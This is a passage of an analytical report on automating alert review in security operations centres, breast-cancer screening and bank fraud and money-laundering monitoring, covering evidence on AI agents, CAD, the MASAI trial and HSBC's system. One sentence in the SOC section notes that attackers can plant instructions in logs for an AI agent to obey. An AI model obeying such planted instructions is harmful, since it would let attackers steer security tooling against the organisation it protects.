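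An engineer quoted in the article said that demonstrations use clean alerts and complete logs, while many live incidents have neither. One forum user tested a language model on 348 known false alarms and one artificial attack. The model missed the attack and classified 71% of the alerts correctly. A program that dismissed every alert would also have missed the attack, but would have been right 99.7% of the time. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed model, but the share of real attacks in the test is closer to that of live work than the share in ALERT-BENCH.

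Chuvakin and Rochford also criticised vendors for blaming weak adoption on buyers who were not "AI-ready". The sample was not random, and Chuvakin had strong views beforehand. He had called people who expect a SOC without humans delusional in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which makes the report's evidence against his view more interesting. Within weeks, an AI-driven monitoring service at a large European company automated the jobs of checking phishing emails, and the security team had to reorganise. The manager in charge regretted not creating new positions for the staff sooner. At an American conservation charity, the only security employee replaced a human monitoring service with an AI platform at about half the cost.

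The phishing case fits earlier experience with playbooks, which also worked best on reports of suspicious email. It shows that automating monitoring can remove jobs quickly where the work is narrow and repetitive, but leaves open how common such cases are and how many phishing emails the new system missed.

Surveys paid for by vendors report much more positive results. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports a survey of 500 security professionals in which 97% described positive outcomes from AI. By contrast, Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* quotes Gartner's estimate that AI SOC agents had reached only 1 to 5% of their market by June 2026. These figures are compatible if most of Rapid7's respondents were using AI assistants inside products they already owned, which Gartner estimated had reached 20 to 50% of their market. A survey by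 the vendor Torq found that 97% of respondents were confident that AI could handle triage, but only 35% used it for triage.

Gartner placed AI SOC agents at the peak of inflated expectations in the same June 2026 chart. Its October 2025 research note, *Innovation Insight*, called the claimed benefits "mostly unproven" and advised companies not to tie the purchase of agents to staff cuts.

### Gartner's forecast that there will never be an autonomous SOC

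Gartner published a forecast for 2025 titled "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". Riedel Networks' *Predict 2025*, a download page for the forecast, quotes Gartner's advice to use AI for "augmentation, not complete replacement". Pete Shoard, one of the Gartner analysts who had warned against treating SOAR as a way to cut staff, explained the reasoning in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025). He said that full automation would need flawless accuracy, which nobody can achieve, and that technology changes so fast that by the time a team has automated one task, ten new problems have appeared.

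The argument about accuracy is weak, because people also make mistakes. Fuchs (2026), in a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, writes that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. A team that checked a random half of its alerts and judged each correctly would still miss about half of the alerts caused by attacks. Real teams do better because they look at the most worrying alerts first. But an employer deciding whether to trust an agent will compare it with the existing staff, and will count the alerts that the staff never open.

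Shoard's point about new problems is stronger. Intrusion detectors did well on known attacks and badly on new ones, and playbooks broke when other software changed. An agent that chooses its own searches should cope better with change, but it still has to learn which activity is normal in a particular organisation, as the campus example showed. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* adds that attackers can plant instructions in the logs an agent reads, hoping it will obey them. It concludes that Gartner's forecast still held in 2026 and that staff would move from tuning detection rules to managing agents.

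The vendor Intezer rejects Gartner's whole approach. Its *Why the “AI SOC Agent” narrative misses the point* argues that a true AI SOC investigates every alert, reaches a verdict and escalates less than 4% of them. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for letting AI respond to threats at machine speed. Speed matters because a person who must approve each action can take longer than the attack. Kaspersky concedes that human approval removes much of an agent's advantage.

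The forecast is of little use for predicting staffing, though. A SOC that closed 99% of its alerts by machine and kept two employees out of 50 would not be autonomous, so "never" would remain true even though almost all the jobs had disappeared. In Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, Gartner analysts Shoard and Jeremy D'Hoinne call the complete replacement of people "fictional", but also write that the need for entry-level staff might fall drastically. They worry that junior analysts would then never gain the experience that senior jobs require.

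Forecasts with dates are more informative. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 organisations "effectively deploying AI" in their security operations centres would reduce the incidents that people have to handle by 30%. This prediction includes a stage, a date and a quantity, but the word "effectively" makes it hard to disprove, because Gartner could say that any organisation without the reduction had deployed AI badly. It is also unclear whether the 30% refers to the number of incidents people handle or to their share of all incidents. If it refers to the share, 43% growth in total incidents would leave people handling as many as before.

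A vendor's marketing made another Gartner forecast much gloomier by leaving out a condition. According to daily.dev's *How to Evaluate AI SOC Agents*, Gartner predicts that 70% of large SOCs will try agents by 2028, but only 15% will improve measurably without structured evaluation. Prophet Security's *Most AI SOC Agents Won't Deliver on Their Promises* shortens this to "Only 15% will see results".

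### Permission to close alerts in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, vendors were selling agents that act alone in some cases. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product, on general sale since July, that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Mike Nichols, an executive at the log-search company Elastic, set the more ambitious goal that only confirmed threats should reach analysts. The product Elastic released in November was more modest, a technical preview whose agents investigate alerts and propose responses (Daws, *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*, 2026).

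An agent's mistakes are harder to notice when it closes alerts than when it blocks accounts. An employee who is wrongly locked out will complain within minutes, and somebody will correct the mistake. If the agent closes an alert on a real intruder, only a recheck of closed alerts would reveal the mistake.

Vendors' advertised figures do not show how often agents wrongly close alerts. Intezer's escalation rate of under 4% could come from excellent judgement or from dismissing too much. In the ALERT-BENCH test, the design that escalated the fewest alerts, 8.5%, missed 54% of the attack alerts. Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of the security firm Cybanetix, told Chuvakin and Rochford that a fall in alerts may only mean that the software is suppressing them. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) makes a similar case from the 2023 breach of the phone-software company 3CX,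 whose own signed program carried the attackers' code. It proposes four tests for an agent to pass before it may close alerts.

Lack of trust still limited the use of AI in SOCs in November 2026. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AI was fast becoming standard equipment but that teams remained wary of it. Labour savings were also uncertain. In February, Gartner (2026) had said that AI improved triage in SOCs but added to staffing pressure and created new training needs.

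| Stage | AI assistants that summarise and answer questions | AI agents that investigate and reach a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | Work 23% faster in a laboratory experiment | Best design caught 97% of attack alerts, most of them easy to separate; common designs on an older model caught 30 to 60% |
| Performance in the field | Incidents resolved about 30% faster by the third month; cause uncertain, effect on accuracy unknown | Useful drafts in one university SOC; share of attacks missed unknown |
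| Permission to close items without human review | No: analysts decide | Partial: some products act alone; how widely companies allow it is unknown |
| Fewer human hours | Unknown | Yes for phishing triage at one company; unknown overall |

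## Computer reading of screening mammograms

The evidence on computer reading of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) is much better than the evidence on AI in security operations centres (SOCs), because a missed breast cancer usually comes to light. The tumour grows, a doctor diagnoses it, and a cancer registry records the date. Researchers can then count the women whose mammograms a radiologist had passed as normal. A security team, by contrast, may never learn about an intruder it missed. The mammogram evidence also covers two generations of software designed to help with the same job.

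Medical studies use different names for the rates in Axelsson's arithmetic. Sensitivity is the detection rate. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening does not flag, so a specificity of 91% means a false-alarm rate of 9%. A recall means calling a woman back for more tests.

### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks patterns on a mammogram that can indicate cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium specks. Radiologists were supposed to read the images unaided first, then turn on the marks and decide whether each marked spot needed more tests. CAD never cleared an exam, so using it as intended added to the radiologist's work.

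The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Its marks were meant to draw attention to subtle cancers that radiologists might otherwise overlook. But in American clinics of the 2000s, radiologists working without CAD missed only about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 exams. If the software leaves an average of two marks on a healthy woman's images, a radiologist has to dismiss more than 3,000 false marks for every missed cancer that CAD could catch. Vara, a Berlin company that sells newer screening software, calls false positives the recurring problem of the CAD generation. Although Vara competes with those products, these figures support its claim.

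Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American clinics from 1998 to 2002, seven of which began using computer-aided detection in that period. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without breast cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 exams barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

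Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. These results answered two objections that defenders of CAD could raise to the study by Fenton and colleagues, that it used film mammograms and that its radiologists were still learning to use the software.

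The clinics were not randomly assigned to use CAD, so the radiologists who worked without it may have been more skilled. To check this, Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had worked both ways. Their odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower when they used CAD. For a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers without CAD, that would mean catching about 78% with it. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or more than twice as large. One possible explanation is that radiologists came to treat an unmarked image as safe, as the university's security analysts may have done with benign verdicts.

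CAD increased detection of ductal carcinoma in situ from 0.9 to 1.2 cases per 1,000 women. In this condition, abnormal cells are confined to a milk duct, and some cases would never become dangerous. Finding more cases helps only if treatment prevents later harm.

### Payment for use

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD was costing over $400 million a year by the time Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from it.

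Medicare paid clinics for using CAD whether or not it found an extra cancer, so a clinic could profit from the tool as long as the fee exceeded the cost of the added work. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and receives an extra $10 for each, or $100,000 in total. If checking the marks takes 20 seconds per exam, the extra work comes to about 56 hours a year, and the clinic comes out ahead at any reasonable price for the software. The costs of the false alarms fall mostly on the women and their insurers.

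The fee may not have caused the whole increase. Clinics were switching from film to digital images in the same years, which made CAD easier to run because nobody had to scan the films first. But poor accuracy results had little visible effect on its use. Fenton's results appeared in 2007, and in 2012 a group of American screening registries still recorded CAD on 83% of digital mammograms.

CAD might have saved labour in screening programmes that use double reading, in which two radiologists read each exam independently. Most European programmes do. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008), a trial of about 31,000 women in England, found that one reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it caught 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. American clinics normally used only one reader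 already, so CAD could not save them a second reading.

### The MASAI trial

Newer software uses deep learning. A neural network learns what suspicious spots look like from a very large number of mammograms with known outcomes, rather than relying on programmers to specify it. It then rates how suspicious a finding or a whole exam is. Clinics can use these ratings to decide how much human attention each exam gets, which they could not do with scattered CAD marks.

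The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this idea against ordinary double reading. Its software scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same product. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, much as CAD had done.

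In the Norwegian study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a later version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that were diagnosed between screenings. Some of those tumours may have been visible when the radiologists judged the images normal, so the software could catch some cancers that double reading had missed.

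*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two ways of reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, presents these results alongside those from the trial's two earlier reports.

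| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of readings | 44% lower | – |

The largest possible reduction in readings under this rule was 50%, because a person still read every exam. A reduction of 44% implies that only about one exam in eight or nine had a second reader. Detection still rose by 29%. The trial changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

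### What the 12% difference in interval cancers means

An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a normal screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers is the closest measure of how many cancers screening missed, although some were too small to see at the screening or had not yet formed. MASAI's main purpose was to check that dropping most second readings did not lead to many more interval cancers.

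The trial tested non-inferiority. Its researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, since 18% is below the 20% limit.

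Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". In the trial, 82 women had interval cancers after AI-supported reading, compared with 93 after double reading, but a difference of 11 cases among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, also calls the fall non-significant, though it judges that the trial confirmed a role for AI in screening. The result is good evidence that a programme can drop most second readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but not that AI prevents them. The worst case that fits the data is about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

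The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but a programme can raise its sensitivity by finding more tumours at screening, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. This is because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from those 11, many of the extra cancers found would probably have turned up at the next screening. Some might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and treating them does only harm.

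The European panel thought overdiagnosis unlikely because most of the additional tumours were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find such cancers early, but slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm can look the same. As Sánchez points out, none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on both is unknown.

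The contrast with CAD still holds. In a randomised trial within a working screening programme, the newer software increased detection and cut the number of readings without lowering specificity. Lund University reported that many Swedish regions had already begun to adopt AI-supported reading.

### From fewer readings to fewer hours

A 44% cut in readings would save only a small share of radiologists' time in Norway, because they spend most of it on other work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 of the country's breast centres, which together read 247,122 screening exams in 2024. They allowed one minute for each of the two readings per exam, more than the measured average of 41 seconds. That comes to about 8,200 hours a year, or 6.5 full-time radiologists, which is 9% of a workforce of about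 71 positions. Most of the remaining time went to work such as examining women with symptoms and following up recalls.

Replacing one of the two readers with software would save 3.3 full-time positions nationwide. MASAI's rule would save about 2.9 at the same reading speed. The actual saving would probably be lower, because MASAI's rule removes readings of low-risk exams, which are usually quick.

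More recalls could cancel the saving from removing a reader, because each recall takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would exceed the saving. By their figures, the break-even rate is about 4.9%. The rise was much smaller in MASAI, where the recall rate among the first 80,000 women was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. A rise of the same proportion in Norway would take up about 0.6 of a position, leaving most of the small saving.

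These estimates depend on how much other work radiologists do, and a centre whose radiologists mostly read screening exams would save a larger share of their time. Hovda and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of AI in Norwegian screening might be better detection, although supporters of AI often present it as an answer to the shortage of radiologists.

### Certification to report exams without a radiologist

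A double-reading programme can save more than half of its readings only if some exams have no human reader. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a study that simulated this approach on 30,724 past Norwegian exams. It would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

On 2 September 2026 Vara (2026) announced that its software had received European certification to report exams it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist must read every other exam. The certificate is a CE mark, which a medical device needs to be sold in the European Union, and it covers only organised screening of women without symptoms. An independent assessor must approve devices in this risk class, but Vara has not said which assessor approved its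 software, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

Vara calls this a world first for breast imaging. In eye care, American regulators had already authorised software called IDx-DR in 2018 to check the retinas of people with diabetes without a specialist. In the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

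### The evidence behind Vara's certificate

Vara names the German PRAIM study as an important part of its evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Bunk is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer. The software tagged 57% of exams as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that prompted radiologists to look again when they passed an exam the software had rated highly suspicious. Detection was 17.6% higher in the group read with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7, and the recall rate was slightly lower.

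In PRAIM, however, radiologists read all the exams, including those tagged normal. They also chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the exams tagged normal quickly, then switched back to their old software for the rest, so the AI group received too many easy cases. The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis and correct for this statistically. Several alternative calculations gave similar results, but the need for this correction makes PRAIM weaker evidence than a randomised trial such as MASAI.

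Eisemann and colleagues later estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. These figures don't by themselves make a strong case for leaving those exams unread, because they compare with screening that uses no AI. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses in the AI group, and a programme can have that benefit while its radiologists still read every exam. Leaving the normal exams unread would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among them, or 1.2% of the group's cancers. Radiologists would have read 59% fewer exams, but those exams accounted for only about 46% of the reading time because they were quicker to read.

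The software may have missed more than the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in exams it had tagged normal. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 such exams, while radiologists in the control group, who read without the AI viewer, found 2.3. The counts are small (20 and 25) and the two groups were not strictly comparable, but this is the pattern to expect if a "normal" tag makes people look less carefully. PRAIM also had no results yet on interval cancers, so its counts leave out tumours that both the software and the radiologists missed.

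Losing one or two cancers in every hundred might be acceptable if radiologists spent the time saved on harder cases. The loss might also be smaller than the difference between a good radiologist and a poor one. But whether to accept it is for a screening programme to decide, and neither the certificate nor PRAIM settles the question.

### Monitoring the unread exams

Software that did well in a study can perform differently on another clinic's machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that this happened with Google's system in Britain's National Health Service. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. The researchers also ran it on live exams at 12 sites, without letting it affect decisions, and found that the data had shifted enough to require new thresholds for what counted as suspicious.

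Vara's answer is a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks changes in X-ray equipment and daily performance signals at each site, as well as rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, though The Next Web notes that the requirement does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

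Such a system should notice quickly if a new X-ray machine changes the software's scores, but a rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. At PRAIM's rates, a site that screens 20,000 women a year would leave about 11,000 exams unread by radiologists, who would have found about two cancers among them. If that number doubled to four, nobody could distinguish the change from chance in a single year, and the missed cancers might take two years to appear. Pooling results from many sites would help, as would having radiologists read a random sample of the exams the software cleared.

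Vara's certified software was on sale to European screening programmes from September, but whether programmes may use it this way depends on national guidelines. The company wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow", and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. Vara says more than half of Germany's organised screening programme uses its software, but that figure covers all uses, including support for radiologists who still read every exam.

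| Stage | CAD | Deep-learning software |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | Mixed results | High: in one Norwegian study, 87% to 93.5% of cancers found at screening got the top risk score |
| Performance in the field | No gain in accuracy in American clinics | Detection up 29% in MASAI, with equal specificity and no large rise in interval cancers |
| Permission to close items without human review | No: radiologists read every exam | Yes in Europe since September 2026, for one product and clearly normal exams; no known use |
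| Fewer human hours | No in the US, where it added a check to each exam | 44% fewer readings in MASAI, equal to about 4% of Norwegian breast radiologists' work; effect on staffing unknown |

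## Card fraud and money laundering: two kinds of transaction monitoring in banks

Banks monitor the same payments for card fraud and money laundering. Card fraud means using a card or its details without the owner's permission. Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime in ways that hide where they came from. Since the 1990s, software has automatically approved or refused suspicious card payments, but analysts still investigate suspected money laundering one alert at a time.

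Much of the difference comes from whether the bank finds out about its mistakes. Cardholders report strange charges they find on their statements, so banks usually learn of missed fraud even faster than doctors learn of a missed breast cancer. A customer whose money laundering goes undetected has no reason to tell the bank.

### Falcon and the scoring of card payments

Shop clerks once had to telephone for permission to accept a credit card. *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014) reports that in the early 1990s criminals were defeating cards' physical security features and counterfeit payments were rising. In September 1992 the American software company HNC introduced Falcon, a program that uses a neural network to assess each payment for fraud before the bank authorises it. Horan wrote as an employee of FICO, which had bought HNC and still sells Falcon.

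According to a press release from HNC (1993), Falcon estimates the probability of fraud by comparing a payment with the cardholder's purchase patterns and the latest fraud trends. When a customer pays, the shop's terminal sends a request to the bank that issued the card. Scoring software of this kind looks up the cardholder's profile, which might include usual amounts, kinds of shop and places. It then measures how the new payment differs, for example in size or time since the last purchase. The neural network combines these measures into a score, using weights it learned from past payments that turned out to be honest or fraudulent. Depending on the score, the bank approves the payment, declines it or asks the cardholder to confirm it, while the customer waits at the till.

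Unlike Denning's intrusion detector, Falcon was trained on confirmed frauds, so it could distinguish purchases that looked like theft from those that were merely unusual, such as purchases made on a holiday abroad.

A bank can set its threshold by comparing costs. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and C the cost of declining an honest payment, mainly an annoyed customer. Declining is cheaper on average when

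p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (L + C)

If declining a legitimate payment costs the bank $10, it should decline a $500 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 2%, but a $20 payment only above 33%. These thresholds are easy to calculate because the bank rarely loses much more than the amount of the payment.

Banks adopted Falcon quickly. The news story *EFalcon Preys on Credit Fraud* (1999) reported that by May 1999 it was monitoring more than 260 million cards, and that most processors used it to check charges before authorising them. In 2017 Sync Magazine reported that Falcon models covered two-thirds of the world's card purchases. FICO now says the software covers more than four billion cards at over 10,000 institutions. These figures measure use, not accuracy, but banks bear much of the cost of card fraud and would have had little reason to keep a detector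 that didn't work.

### What banks learn from disputed charges

Most cardholders see their statements within weeks and dispute charges they don't recognise. Each dispute gives the bank a labelled example of fraud, and each payment that nobody disputes is probably honest. Some labels are wrong because people overlook small thefts and occasionally dispute purchases they made themselves. But new labels keep arriving, like users' corrections to a spam filter, and they show how criminals have changed their methods.

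According to Machine Learning Times, a small group of banks combined their data in 1992 so that HNC could train Falcon on all of it. The article adds that almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent at the time, which seems too high to accept without better evidence. Today the share is well under 0.1%.

At such a low base rate, a card-fraud detector has the same problem with false alarms as an intrusion detector. Suppose one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, and the software catches 70% of frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in 500. Out of a million payments, it would flag 350 frauds and about 2,000 honest purchases, so only 15% of its alerts would be real. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 390 hours to check them all. A bank can avoid most of that work by texting the cardholder, who knows whether they made the payment and replies in seconds. Card fraud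 was therefore suitable for automation even when most alerts were false.

FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* reports that card fraud losses have fallen dramatically worldwide since 1992. Banks also put chips in cards and added checks on online purchases over that period, so Falcon's share of any improvement is unknown. The article also shows that people remained involved. FICO attached reasons to Falcon's scores to help analysts act on the transactions most likely to be fraudulent. Staff also deal with disputes, talk to customers who cannot confirm a payment by text, and look for gangs behind groups of related frauds.

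### From a rule to a suspicious activity report

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes bureau. The process usually starts with a software rule, which might raise an alert when a customer makes several cash deposits in a week, each slightly below $10,000. Banks must report any cash deposit above that amount, suspicious or not. An analyst then looks at the customer's occupation, earlier payments and business partners. If the customer owns a restaurant and the deposits match its cash sales, the analyst closes the alert with a note. Otherwise the alert becomes a case, and an investigator decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

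According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of at least $5,000 that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" involve illegal funds or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also report transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts that call for a report.

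A cardholder can tell the bank whether a payment was fraudulent, but a bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) seldom finds out whether its suspicion was correct. Police may investigate for years, or may never open the report because they have more urgent work. A vendor's press release on FF News quotes McKinsey's estimate that 80% to 90% of the reports that follow from alerts are "not acted upon". The bank cannot tell whether such a report was wrong or was correct but ignored.

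Software that learns from past cases therefore learns mostly which alerts earlier analysts found suspicious. If those analysts usually missed a method of laundering, the software will tend to miss it too, and no customer will dispute the missed transactions. Banks are also less able to pool information. A launderer may spread money across five banks, each of which sees only its own part of the activity. SARs are confidential, and FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that American rules generally prohibit a bank from sharing them even with its own staff abroad.

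### The origin of the 95% false-alarm figure

People in the industry often say that about 95% of money-laundering alerts are false alarms. Retail Banker International says the number "keeps popping up", but publications credit it to different sources. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's blog, attributes a range of 90% to 95% to a report by the accounting firm PwC. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a paper on Columbia University's website, gives the same range with a footnote. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* credits the 95% figure to Global Investigations Review, a legal journal, while McKinsey puts the rate at "more than 90%" at most banks.

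These publications repeat other organisations' estimates of the rate, often to help sell a replacement for the old systems, and none includes its own measurement. The similar figures may all come from one or two early estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence. A rate around nine in ten is plausible, given how rare laundering is among ordinary payments, but there is no good basis for choosing between 90% and 95%. The difference matters because an analyst would write up one alert in ten at 90% but only half as many at 95%.

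"False" is also used loosely. It usually describes an alert that did not lead to a SAR, but an analyst's decision not to file one doesn't prove that the customer was innocent. If analysts became careless and dismissed more alerts about real laundering, the measured false-alarm rate would go up.

A high rate of false alerts can be sensible for a bank. For example, if a review costs $50 and the bank expects each missed report to cost it $10,000 in penalties and clean-up, it should review every alert with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being real, even though up to 199 in 200 of those reviews will find nothing. Both amounts are invented, and no bank can know the second, since it may miss a thousand reports without penalty and then pay an enormous fine. That uncertainty leads cautious banks to accept more alerts. Software changes can also increase the number by accident. Furst reports hearing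 from colleagues about a monitoring system that went from a few hundred alerts a month to thousands after an upgrade.

### HSBC's system, built with Google

The best-known attempt to replace such rules with machine learning is Dynamic Risk Assessment, a system that the British bank HSBC developed with Google. It went live in Britain in late 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore in late 2022, according to *HSBC*, a study that the research firm Celent wrote for an award and that Google hosts. Celent also reports that re-examining 24 months of British transactions used to take about a month and now takes a few days.

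HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* claims that the bank finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false-positive cases. Google Cloud (2023) cited HSBC's detection figure when it launched the software as a product for other banks. The two companies have since described the results differently. A post by HSBC on Google Cloud reports 60% fewer *alerts*, which is not the same as 60% fewer false positives. Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI* refers to "confirmed suspicious activity" instead of HSBC's "financial crime", and notes in a footnote that HSBC measured the results. In 2025, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models described the gain as more than twice as many suspicious activity reports, found four times faster (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*).

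Both companies benefit from a good result. Google sells the product, and in June 2026 HSBC (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Google that includes financial crime work. But the claims probably reflect a real gain in efficiency, because the system has run in several countries for years and a bank that invented an improvement of this size would risk trouble with its regulators. The share of laundering that the system catches can't be calculated, since nobody knows how much laundered money passes through HSBC.

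They also don't show that HSBC's investigators have less to do. The table applies the claims to an invented bank whose old rules produced 1,000 alerts, 95% of them false. At this bank, it takes half an hour to close a false alarm and four hours to investigate and report a real case.

| | Old rules | New system, twice as many real cases | New system, four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 50 | 100 | 200 |
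| False alarms | 950 | 380 | 380 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Hours of work | 675 | 590 | 990 |

If the new system finds twice as many real cases, the work falls by 13%, but if it finds four times as many, the work rises by 47%, because reports take longer than false alarms. Either result would help law enforcement if the extra reports were useful, but only the first would reduce the need for staff.

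### Language models as money-laundering analysts

HSBC's system flags customers, and people still investigate them. Newer products are meant to do the investigating too. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, December 2026) describes a test in which Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks, had 14 leading AI models investigate 79 alerts. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and write an accurate record that the bank could defend later.

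The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the time. Across all the models, decisions matched those of human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. The average pass rate fell to 13% in cases with ten or more counterparties (people or firms that dealt with the customer), and in 24 of the 79 cases every model failed.

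The AI agents in the ALERT-BENCH security test often erred because they treated an empty search as proof that the activity was harmless. When models erred in Bretton's test, they usually had the facts but drew the wrong conclusion. Errors of judgement accounted for at least 70% of incorrect decisions for 11 of the 14 models. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless alerts, and missed escalations are the more dangerous error for a bank.

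Bretton has a commercial reason to show that a general model is not enough on its own. The test also compares models with analysts' decisions, and good analysts may disagree about what is suspicious. If they agreed only 75% of the time, 65% agreement would look better. But the poor results on complicated cases are hard to attribute to these problems alone, and the models included recent ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

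Vendors make bolder promises about a narrower task, which is checking customers against sanctions lists, lists of politicians and bad news reports. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, September 2026) describes a product that, according to its maker, resolves up to 95% of the alerts from these checks. Resolving an alert often means working out whether the customer is the person named or only shares their name, and a date of birth may settle it. The advertised rate doesn't measure how many true matches the product dismisses.

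### Alerts that nobody investigated at Merrill Lynch

Banks used simpler software to decide which alerts people would see long before anyone proposed AI agents for the job. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes such a system at the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch and its owner, Bank of America. A program called Event Processor collected alerts from monitoring software and employees, combined related ones into groups and gave each group a risk score. A group that scored 20 or more became a case for investigators. New alerts could raise a lower-scoring group's score, but its old alerts expired uninvestigated after 13 months.

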